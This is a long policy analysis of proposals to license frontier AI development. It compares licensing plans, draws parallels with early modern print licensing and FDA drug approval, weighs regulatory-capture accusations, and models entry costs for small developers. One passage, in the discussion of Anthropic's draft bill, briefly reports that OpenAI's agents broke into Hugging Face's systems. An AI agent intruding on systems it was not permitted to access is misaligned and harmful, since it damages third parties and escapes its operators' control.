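| Proposal | Trigger | Issuing body | What the developer must show | Permission to train or release | Exempt | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | AI work above a capability threshold | New US agency | Compliance with safety standards; independent audits | Both | Smaller-scale work | Agency takes the licence away |
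| OpenAI's superintelligence post, May 2023 | Capability or computing threshold | International authority | Inspections, audits and safety tests | Limits on release; training not stated | Projects below the threshold | Not stated |
| Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | Highly capable models; large AI data centres | New US agency | Notice of large training runs, risk assessment, tests | Release, with checks from training onwards | Less capable models | Not stated |
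| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | General-purpose models that could be severely dangerous | Not settled | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, suitable safeguards | Release, perhaps training | Specialised models | New risk assessment; changed safeguards |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Models like GPT-4; high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | Risk management, testing, data governance, incident reports | Not stated | Other models | Not stated; licence depends on continued compliance |
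| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | More than 10^26 training operations | Department of Energy | Participation in testing; information on request | Release | Smaller models | No licence to withdraw; daily fines |
| Hassett's suggestion, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | That the model is safe | Release | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Models at or near the frontier | Federal agency, with licensed private testers | Risk assessment, tests, safeguards that match capability | Government can block either, and internal use | Developers away from the frontier | Government blocks further use |

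### Caps, exclusive rights and vetoes

All the proposals would let any developer that met the standard qualify for a licence, no matter how many others already held one, whereas the 1637 cap on the number of printers could exclude a qualified printer.

Of these proposals, OpenAI's superintelligence post comes closest to a closed group. OpenAI suggested that major governments could set up a single project that many current efforts would join. Such a project could shut outsiders out of frontier work, as the English Stock shut them out of publishing almanacs, though the post did not say that it should exclude anyone. As an alternative, OpenAI suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year.

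Amodei's waiting period also limits speed, and its effect on newcomers depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. Suppose a leading company finishes a much better model on 1 March. With a 90-day wait, it could not use that model to improve the next one until 30 May, while its rivals could keep working with their existing models. This would help the rivals catch up, and the delay is long enough to matter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But this assumes that the definition means capabilities greater than those of the best model anywhere. If it means greater than those of the developer's own last model, a newcomer making its first jump to the frontier would have to wait too. The 1586 halt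 on new presses did not have this ambiguity, since it stopped newcomers and left established printers alone.

Although nobody proposes a royal patent for AI, a literal copy of American drug regulation would introduce something a little like one. For five years, rivals generally cannot win approval for a copy of a genuinely new drug by relying on its maker's test data. This protection is meant to reward expensive research, and a rival can still run its own trials. There is no sign that Hassett meant to include this, but "an FDA for AI" could mean a system with or without temporary exclusive rights.

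Existing firms would have no formal veto over new entrants, but two of the proposals could give them some influence. The first is Microsoft's licence for data centres. A start-up that did not own a licensed data centre would have to rent from a company that did, quite possibly one that sold competing models, much as a bookseller in 1638 needed a master printer willing to take the job. Microsoft runs data centres on a very large scale. Its blueprint did not limit the number of licensed data centres, so an operator who turned a customer away would risk losing the business to another. That risk was smaller for master printers because there were only twenty of them.

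The second is the testing by private organisations in Amodei's plan. A tester who depended on the leading companies for money or staff could be harder on their rivals. Hot Air alleges that Anthropic's associates already dominate the field, but its evidence is largely personal connections. The Wardens of the Stationers' Company, who decided what other members could enter in the Register, were in the trade themselves. A law could bar AI companies from owning or funding the testers, and the senators had already proposed conflict-of-interest rules in 2023.

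Anderljung and colleagues also propose setting safety standards through "multi-stakeholder processes", in which the leading developers would presumably take part. Those developers could press for tests that suited their own methods, but academics, civil society groups and smaller firms could press for different ones.

### What is law in December 2026

No American developer needs a federal licence to train or release a frontier model. Amodei's principles are an outline, Hassett's approval system does not exist, and Congress has not passed the 2025 bill. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very large harm, according to the Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026).

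The existing laws are state laws, and they require developers to disclose information but not to get prior permission. Amodei lists three that Anthropic supported: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He says their approach is to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that the public can see risks as they emerge.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates frontier AI developers without requiring a licence. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model, but no official has to read the report first. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

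Disclosure is weak because a company can comply on paper. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy. He thinks less scrupulous developers could also game the risk assessments in Amodei's first principle.

New York has passed the RAISE Act but is not yet enforcing its main duties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that prohibition would not have been a licensing requirement, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the state would have intervened afterwards. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

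The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and manage serious risks, but they do not have to wait for approval. China comes closer to licensing. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must undergo a security assessment and file with the government, which in practice works much like getting permission to launch. The rules also govern chatbots' political content, so they resemble the English print licence more than any of the American safety proposals do.

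Federal law in the United States could change after the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes beyond licensing. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Amodei opposes a pause. He wants a federal law that lets states set stricter rules in most areas and keeps companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

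## Whether large AI firms seek licensing to keep rivals out

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have asked the American government for rules that would apply to their own models. Companies seldom do this, and critics suspect the firms expect the rules to hurt their competitors more than themselves.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), used American laws against selling alcohol to explain how a business can profit from a rule that other people want for good reasons. A review from the Independent Institute explains that Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol was evil, while bootleggers supported them because their incomes rose. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to shut the legal sellers, whose customers then went to the bootleggers. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

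Yandle wrote the article while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He concluded that industry and labour want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "crude", though economists had by then applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

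The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made probably the strongest case for applying the theory to AI. It casts the researchers and campaigners who fear an AI disaster as the Baptists, and accepts that many of them are sincere. In its account, they persuade legislators to act, but the legislators don't understand the technology well enough to write the rules, so they ask the developers for help. The developers steer them towards rules that weigh most heavily on smaller firms. R Street argues that even if some developers share the campaigners' fears, the outcome is the same as if they had lobbied for a favourable law directly.

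R Street also explains why the leading firms might want protection now. By its account, quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. A company that can't rely on staying ahead has more reason to seek help from the state. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, R Street describes the likely result as "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

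Groups outside the AI industry could also seek regulation for their own gain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all of whom could press a central regulator to protect them. If they succeeded, the regulator would hold back every AI developer, including the largest.

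The theory is hard to test on AI because the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Parker was both in 1643, when his *Humble Remonstrance* warned of sedition and asked for protection of the Stationers' titles. An executive who fears AI could give the same Senate testimony as one who fears competitors. Their companies' lobbying on particular laws is better evidence. A firm that wanted to keep rivals out should favour demanding rules and a regulator with real power over entry, while one that mainly wanted to be left alone should favour weak rules, high thresholds and a regulator with little power.

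### Who has made the accusation

In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman's testimony, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licences would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They wrote that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". If it succeeded, they expected the licensed companies to gain influence over later policy too, because those companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

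Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that no government could enforce a licence for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million to train, and thought licensing would gain a few years at most. This argument is hard to reconcile with their warning about concentration, since a licence that developers can ignore gives incumbents little protection. Both arguments hold only if law-abiding start-ups obeyed the rule while malicious developers ignored it. That is quite possible, and it would be bad for both competition and safety.

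Several prominent people made similar accusations later in 2023. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's term "bootleggers" for AI executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source developers. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, warned that restricting access to powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's AI laboratory, thought some large companies were promoting fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in his accusation.

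In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that California's SB 53 was aimed at the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 because it did not expect AI development to pause until Washington acted.

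Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, took a more moderate position in November 2026. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks their lead over cheaper competitors is fragile, and he doesn't want governments to let them form "a safety cartel". Unlike Andreessen, he wants regulation, and he points to the EU's AI Act as a model because the leading companies weren't the only ones with a say in what it requires.

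### What the companies have lobbied for

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is an early reason to doubt its public position. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to consider licences, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes his report among the evidence that many companies support regulation in public but are much less keen in private.

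This is evidence of inconsistency, but a softer AI Act would not have kept anyone out of the market. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described other industry attempts to weaken the Act by raising its computing threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Both changes would have freed more developers from the rules. Not all the lobbyists worked for incumbents. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it.

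OpenAI could also have meant what it said in both places. It asked for licences only above a threshold of capability, and a company can want strict rules for the most dangerous models and light ones for everything else. A cynic would answer that a company gives up little by supporting strict rules for models that nobody has built yet.

Some of the largest firms and investors oppose licensing outright. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterm elections, much of it to resist AI regulation, and later withdrew $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz promised in 2023 to fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. It later helped set up a political fund with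 tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies" (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed that fund. He signed the company's statement of November 2026, which came close to proposing licences. Either he changed his mind or he wants a specific kind of regulation.

Meta opposes licensing even though it could afford the lawyers and tests as easily as anyone, which is evidence against the view that licences would obviously benefit big technology companies. Incumbents have different interests. Meta built much of its AI strategy on open-weight models, which a licence might restrict, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they keep private. The opposition of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz therefore rules out a common plan by the whole industry, though one or two leading developers could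 still be seeking protection from rivals.

The proposed thresholds also count against the accusation. Anthropic's June framework would exempt small start-ups by setting minimum levels of revenue or research spending, and a company trying to suppress start-ups would be unlikely to propose that. But a large company might worry more about rivals nearly its own size, which the framework would still cover.

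The leading American developers may fear Chinese competitors more than either. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones in September 2026. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning American policymakers about Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the companies' requests for slower development "very suspicious". She thinks they have both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". But restricting exports of advanced chips would hold back Chinese rivals more directly than an American licence would, and OpenAI reportedly supports such restrictions.

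### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence of what a leading developer asks for in private is a draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices. Politico covered it on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft put the company's published framework into legislative form.

Critics disliked Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill at once. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put its business interests ahead of safety. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the objections a few days later, and Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply at length.

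| Subject | The draft | Main objection | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Congress would give up working state laws for a weak federal one | Anthropic will make clearer that states keep a role, including in standards for evaluators |
| Blocking a model | Only the Commerce Department can act, by asking a federal judge in Washington | Too slow and too hard to use in an emergency | The power needs safeguards against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it |
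| Level of risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Serious incidents would fall below it | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Evaluators | Developers can pay them, provided the fee does not depend on the result | Developers could choose lenient ones | Anthropic is still working on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping" |

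Real cases support the objection about the level of risk. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Zvi thinks any reasonable person would want the law to require a developer to report such an event. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

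Anthropic had also written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft would have overridden state laws, and its critics did not think it supplied a strong federal one. Cimino says Anthropic's policy is still that only a very strong federal standard should override state safety laws. He also says some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves states free to regulate. That is a fair point about how bills pass, but it doesn't explain why the federal standard was weak.

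All this is decent evidence that Anthropic wanted lighter regulation than its public statements suggested, but poor evidence that it wanted to keep rivals out. A firm that hoped to use the law against competitors would want the government to be able to stop their models easily, and this draft made it very hard to stop any company's models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found that the draft gave the government almost no power to make rules, while the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members had introduced that summer, gave it strong powers. According to Stigler's theory, an industry wants a regulator that controls entry, and the draft would have created little regulatory power for Anthropic to capture.

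The clause on evaluators is the most likely to favour incumbents. An evaluator whose income came mostly from two or three leading developers would have reason to please them, and perhaps less reason to be quick or generous with a newcomer. But the clause would let newcomers as well as incumbents shop for a lenient evaluator.

Anthropic had an obvious motive of another kind, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, thought even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers if he didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Zvi judged similar facts more harshly. He thought Anthropic worried more that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it might be unable to enforce them against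 everyone.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his five principles, which would give an agency far more power than the draft would. Cimino had said that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language. A sceptic could reasonably say that Anthropic asks for strict rules in essays but lenient ones in bills. The promised revision will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either the essays or the draft.

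*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he founded Anthropic to make other companies' models safer as well as its own. Anthropic has also voluntarily adopted some of the five principles, which burdens it but not its competitors. This is some evidence of sincerity, though a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

### Two studies of industry influence

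Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most were Americans in government, universities and think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers asked what the industry wanted and how it tried to get it, and showed the experts a list of possible methods. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13.

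Most of the experts feared that the industry's influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts were doubtful. One said that AI companies weren't trying to build barriers to entry because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applies. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

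A former congressional staffer described a motive that fits licensing well. The staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, since they would avoid new costs and their competitors would have to meet the same standard.

The sample was small and not random, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. Showing the experts a list of methods may also have affected which ones they mentioned. The interviews took place before anyone was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the experts could say little about capture of enforcement. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

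Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a pool collected by a group of experts. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two researchers labelled each article separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none.

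These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Before their discussions, the two researchers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection, which was already about corporate capture, and in 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The list also counts a company's disregard for existing law, such as copyright or privacy law, as a form of capture, which may be serious misconduct but differs greatly from what Stigler meant by capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

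None of the 27 mechanisms is specifically about requests for licences or stricter rules, although lobbying for a licence would presumably be counted under lobbying. Birhane and colleagues most often found the arguments that regulation stifles innovation (in 16 per cent of the articles) and that it is red tape (in 15 per cent). A company campaigning for licences would be unlikely to use either argument.

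Both studies are therefore mainly about companies that want less regulation. Wei and colleagues say that people who talk about capture in AI usually mean instead that incumbents support strict rules, such as licences, to block new competitors. Neither study rules this out, and the latest article in the Reuters sample is from March 2025, more than a year before Amodei asked for binding federal rules. But together they suggest that in 2023 and 2024 the industry put much more effort into resisting rules than into seeking licences.

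### Motive and merit

A memo in which an AI executive admitted to wanting licences in order to crush start-ups would reveal his motive, but not what the licences would do. Similarly, whether a ban on Sunday liquor sales reduces drunkenness does not depend on what bootleggers hoped for. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns at length that AI companies may capture their regulators, but grants that this does not make all regulation "futile or malign".

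Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public interest, so a company that persuades a government to adopt a good rule does not meet the definition. By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan were premature to call the lobbying of 2023 regulatory capture, since Congress has not passed a licensing law.

Critics who attribute large firms' support for licensing to self-interest can be accused of self-interest too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that a licence might burden, and LeCun worked for a company that gave away its models' weights. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that serve the accuser's own interests, and they cite both Andreessen and LeCun. One writer calls it *reverse regulatory capture* when an industry uses the accusation to escape regulation altogether. Rejecting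 every argument from an interested party would mean ignoring most of what both sides have said about licensing.

A legislator who suspects self-interest should still read the thresholds, the tests and the rules on who pays the evaluators with particular care, because a company can gain a great deal from a few words there. If he concludes that Anthropic wrote the clause on evaluators for its own convenience, he has a good reason to find another way to pay them, but he would need a separate argument to conclude that nobody should evaluate the models.

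## How a licence would change the cost of entry

A licensing law can protect an AI company from competitors only by making it harder for them to enter the market. That could happen even if every developer that met the standard got a licence, because meeting the standard takes money and time, and some developers have much less of both.

A developer seeking a licence would have to pay for tests, security and paperwork. It would earn nothing from the model while it waited for a decision, and the agency might refuse. A company that had dealt with the agency before would probably find the process quicker and cheaper than a newcomer.

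Most of the money spent on getting a licence would probably go on tests. Carpenter and Ezell write in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the main cost of drug approval is the experiments a company has to run first, rather than the agency's decision. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that discovery and laboratory work take up to six years, trials on people up to nine, and the FDA's review a little over one. Tests on AI models are much faster than clinical trials, so the time an agency takes to review them could make up a larger share of the total delay.

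### An entry condition

A firm should enter the market if the profit it expects, reduced for delay and for the risk of refusal, exceeds the cost of training plus the cost of the licence:

p × s × V > T + L

V is the profit, before training costs, that the firm would expect if it could release the model at once. T is the cost of training, and L is the cost of getting the licence. The chance of approval is p, and s is the share of the profit that remains after the wait for a licence. Without a licensing law, p and s both equal 1 and L is zero, so the firm enters whenever V is greater than T.

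Delay is expensive in AI because models go out of date quickly. Suppose the monthly profit a model could earn halves every eight months from the day it is ready, whether or not it is on sale. A three-month wait would then leave 77 per cent of the total profit, and a six-month wait 59 per cent. The eight-month figure comes from the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the cost of matching a given model falls. Profits could fall faster or more slowly.

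The table applies the condition to two training runs. The training costs are roughly realistic. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites speculation that OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. The other numbers are invented for illustration. Each developer expects to earn 50 per cent more than it spends on training, and faces a $20 million licence cost, a three-month wait and certain approval.

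| Illustrative figures, $ million | Frontier run | Cheap run |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 1,000 | 5 |
| Profit before training cost, if released at once | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Net gain without a licence | 500 | 2.5 |
| Profit left after a three-month wait | 1,157 | 5.8 |
| Licence cost | 20 | 20 |
| Net gain with a licence | 137 | −19.2 |

The licence adds 2 per cent to the cost of the large run and 400 per cent to the cost of the small one. With these margins and this wait, the frontier developer goes ahead, the small developer gives up, and no run costing less than about $128 million would be worth licensing.

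The delay costs the large developer far more, about $343 million, but both developers lose the same 23 per cent. If the wait grew to five months, neither run would be profitable, even with a free licence. A slow agency could therefore stop frontier entry, including by large firms. In the meantime, an incumbent could still sell its older models, while a start-up would have to pay its staff from savings.

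Uncertainty about approval is also worse for newcomers. Suppose an experienced company has a 95 per cent chance of approval for the billion-dollar run and a newcomer has an 80 per cent chance. The experienced company would gain about $79 million on average and the newcomer would lose about $95 million, so only the experienced company enters. In practice a refusal would often mean more safety work and another application, but the delay could be nearly as bad as a final refusal because the model loses value every month.

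If the agency decides before training rather than after it, a refusal costs the newcomer its $20 million but not the $1 billion. With the same 80 per cent chance and the same three-month delay, the newcomer could expect to gain about $105 million, so it would apply. Provided the agency doesn't change its mind once the model exists, requiring permission to train may burden entrants less than requiring permission to release, though it sounds more intrusive. Amodei's principles would let the government block a model at either stage, so a developer could pass the first check, spend the money and fail the second.

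### Thresholds and falling training costs

A threshold that exempts the $5 million run solves the small developer's problem but creates one for a developer that wants to grow. A company that expects a $50 million training run to earn $75 million would gain $25 million without a licence and lose about $12 million with one. It would probably train a smaller model to stay exempt, leaving the incumbents with one fewer challenger.

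Thresholds also go out of date. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approving frontier models along the lines of aircraft certification, discusses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It estimates that training a model with the capabilities implied by that threshold cost over $150 million in 2024, and forecasts that this would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030.

The forecast combines two trends. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the first trend cuts the cost by a factor of 64 and the second by a factor of 4. Together they would reduce a cost of $150 million to about $600,000, close to the forecast.

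*Certified Safe* warns that with an unchanged threshold, the agency could end up regulating anyone who owned a few chips. This is true if the threshold is based on capability. A start-up in 2028 could train a model as capable as the best of 2024 for $1 million, and would then need a licence costing, on the invented figures, twenty times as much. A threshold based on computing power would mostly cover too few models instead. The start-up's model would need only a sixty-fourth as much computing power as the 2024 model, so it would escape the rule however dangerous it was.

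Even a computing threshold would gradually apply to smaller firms, because 10^26 operations get cheaper as chips improve. If the cost keeps halving every two years, a run that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $38 million in 2028, well below the $128 million at which the illustrative licence becomes affordable.

Changes in the price of chips have less effect on thresholds based on revenue or research spending. A company that earns $500 million a year from AI, the revenue figure in Anthropic's June framework, can pay $20 million for a licence whatever chips cost. But such a threshold exempts a small company with a dangerous model, so a government has to decide how much of that risk to accept for the sake of competition. If Congress adopted the capability threshold that Anthropic eventually wants but neglected the annual reviews, the licence requirement would apply to smaller firms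 every year.

### Evidence from drug approval

Since 1938, American companies have had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug is safe before they can sell it, so there is a long record to study. In an early mathematical model of the agency, Carpenter showed that a regulator not captured by industry could still favour companies with more applications. They could expect faster approvals and a higher chance of approval, even if their reputation for safety was below average.

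In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010) looked for a related advantage in FDA data, using a statistical method for waiting times to test whether the first drugs for a disease were approved faster than later ones. They found that later drugs waited longer. Approval took about 3.6 months longer for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue. Because the measure is logarithmic, being second instead of first added more to the wait than being tenth instead of ninth.

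Regulatory capture could explain this, but so could pressure from patients. When a disease has no treatment, patients and their doctors push the agency hard to approve one. Once they have a drug, they push less, and the agency can review the next one more slowly, even if it is better. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues found the pattern more consistent with patient pressure. A regulator that is trying to please the public can therefore end up protecting incumbents.

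A delay of 3.6 months is small for a drug that took ten years to develop, but under the assumptions used above, it would cut an AI model's profit by 27 per cent. The cause of the delay may not apply to AI, however. A drug treats a particular disease, whereas frontier models do many things at once and replace each other within months, so an AI agency might never face a group of customers that was satisfied with the first product and indifferent to the second. The advantage of experience is more likely to apply, since an agency would learn which developers' test results it could trust, but it too may fade. The economist Mary Olson reported in 1999 that the advantage some firms had enjoyed at the FDA had disappeared.

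Delay may also discourage companies from starting work. A study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, compared disease categories and found one fewer drug in development, on average, where FDA reviews had taken three months longer. The study adjusted for the prices of existing drugs and spending on them, but some diseases are harder to treat, which could cause both long reviews and few new drugs. The result also doesn't show whether the companies that stayed away were small.

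*Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency was approving more of them. The paper expects an AI agency to speed up with experience too. But 11 months would still be far too slow for AI. On the illustrative figures, it would leave 39 per cent of the profit from the billion-dollar run, far too little to cover the cost of training.

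### Evidence from data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018, imposed compliance costs on large and small companies alike, though it is not a licensing law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained the most market share.

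The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but changes persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

Small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them, whether or not they could afford to comply, and the same could happen in AI. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might prefer a developer that was certain to keep its licence. But the GDPR let suppliers keep trading without prior approval, and the researchers measured websites' choices among existing suppliers, not how many new ones started up. Their results are decent evidence that a costly rule can quickly favour the largest firms, but weak evidence about how long the advantage would last under a licence, which could keep a small firm out of the market until it qualified.

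### Small developers and the proposed remedies

Carpenter and Ezell see two possible futures for the industry. If training keeps getting more expensive, a few rich companies will dominate, and they will have the staff to satisfy a regulator. If better methods make training cheap, many smaller organisations could build powerful models, but they would be less able to test and report on them rigorously. Companies that adapt someone else's model would also struggle, because they often lack the information about it that a regulator would want.

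They also suggest, though they admit there is no proof, that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few firms. An agency can watch five developers closely but not five hundred. This should worry critics more than the cost of compliance does, because even an honest regulator would then have a reason to prefer a concentrated industry. The Tudor and Stuart governments had a similar reason for capping the number of master printers.

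*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small and entering firms as less serious, calling it a "shallow challenge" because a high threshold would exempt most of them and the government could subsidise the rest. But it calls the threshold itself a deep challenge, along with the time that approval would add. Its argument about small firms therefore depends on solving one of the problems it considers deep.

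Subsidies could come from fees on the companies that use the system. Such fees provided more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. An AI agency could charge large developers more and use the money to subsidise applications from small ones. *Certified Safe* warns that fees carry a risk of regulatory capture, and the risk would be greater in AI, where two or three companies might provide most of the agency's funding.

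Scaling the fee would do little by itself if testing is the main expense. If $2 million of the illustrative $20 million were a fee, waiving it would leave the small developer with an $18 million bill for a $5 million model. Public testing would help much more. If the government ran every test and covered the whole $20 million, the small developer would gain about $0.8 million and enter, although the wait would still cost it more than two-thirds of what it would have earned if no licence were required.

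The agency could save money by reusing automated tests from developers it trusts, as *Certified Safe* suggests. But newcomers would then have to pass tests that incumbents had designed around their own models.

Early advice could shorten the wait. Senior FDA staff give some drugs extra attention throughout development, and ITIF reports that this cut late-stage development time by 23 per cent. The FDA picks drugs whose early results suggest a big improvement over existing treatments, so these drugs might have moved faster anyway. If an AI agency could cut a three-month wait by the same proportion, it would save about $70 million on the billion-dollar run.

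*Certified Safe* suggests a tiered system, with reporting requirements for smaller models, full certification only for the largest, and an agency free to move the thresholds. This is probably the best of the remedies, because a growing company would meet the costs in stages instead of all at once at a single threshold. But it also gives the agency a lot of discretion, and incumbents would lobby over every adjustment.

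### The market without licences

The effect of a licence also depends on how much competition there would be without one. If AI is heading for monopoly anyway, a licence would reduce competition only slightly.

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are the usual example, because a second line between the same towns is expensive to build and carries traffic that the first could have handled. AI looks similar in one respect, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap.

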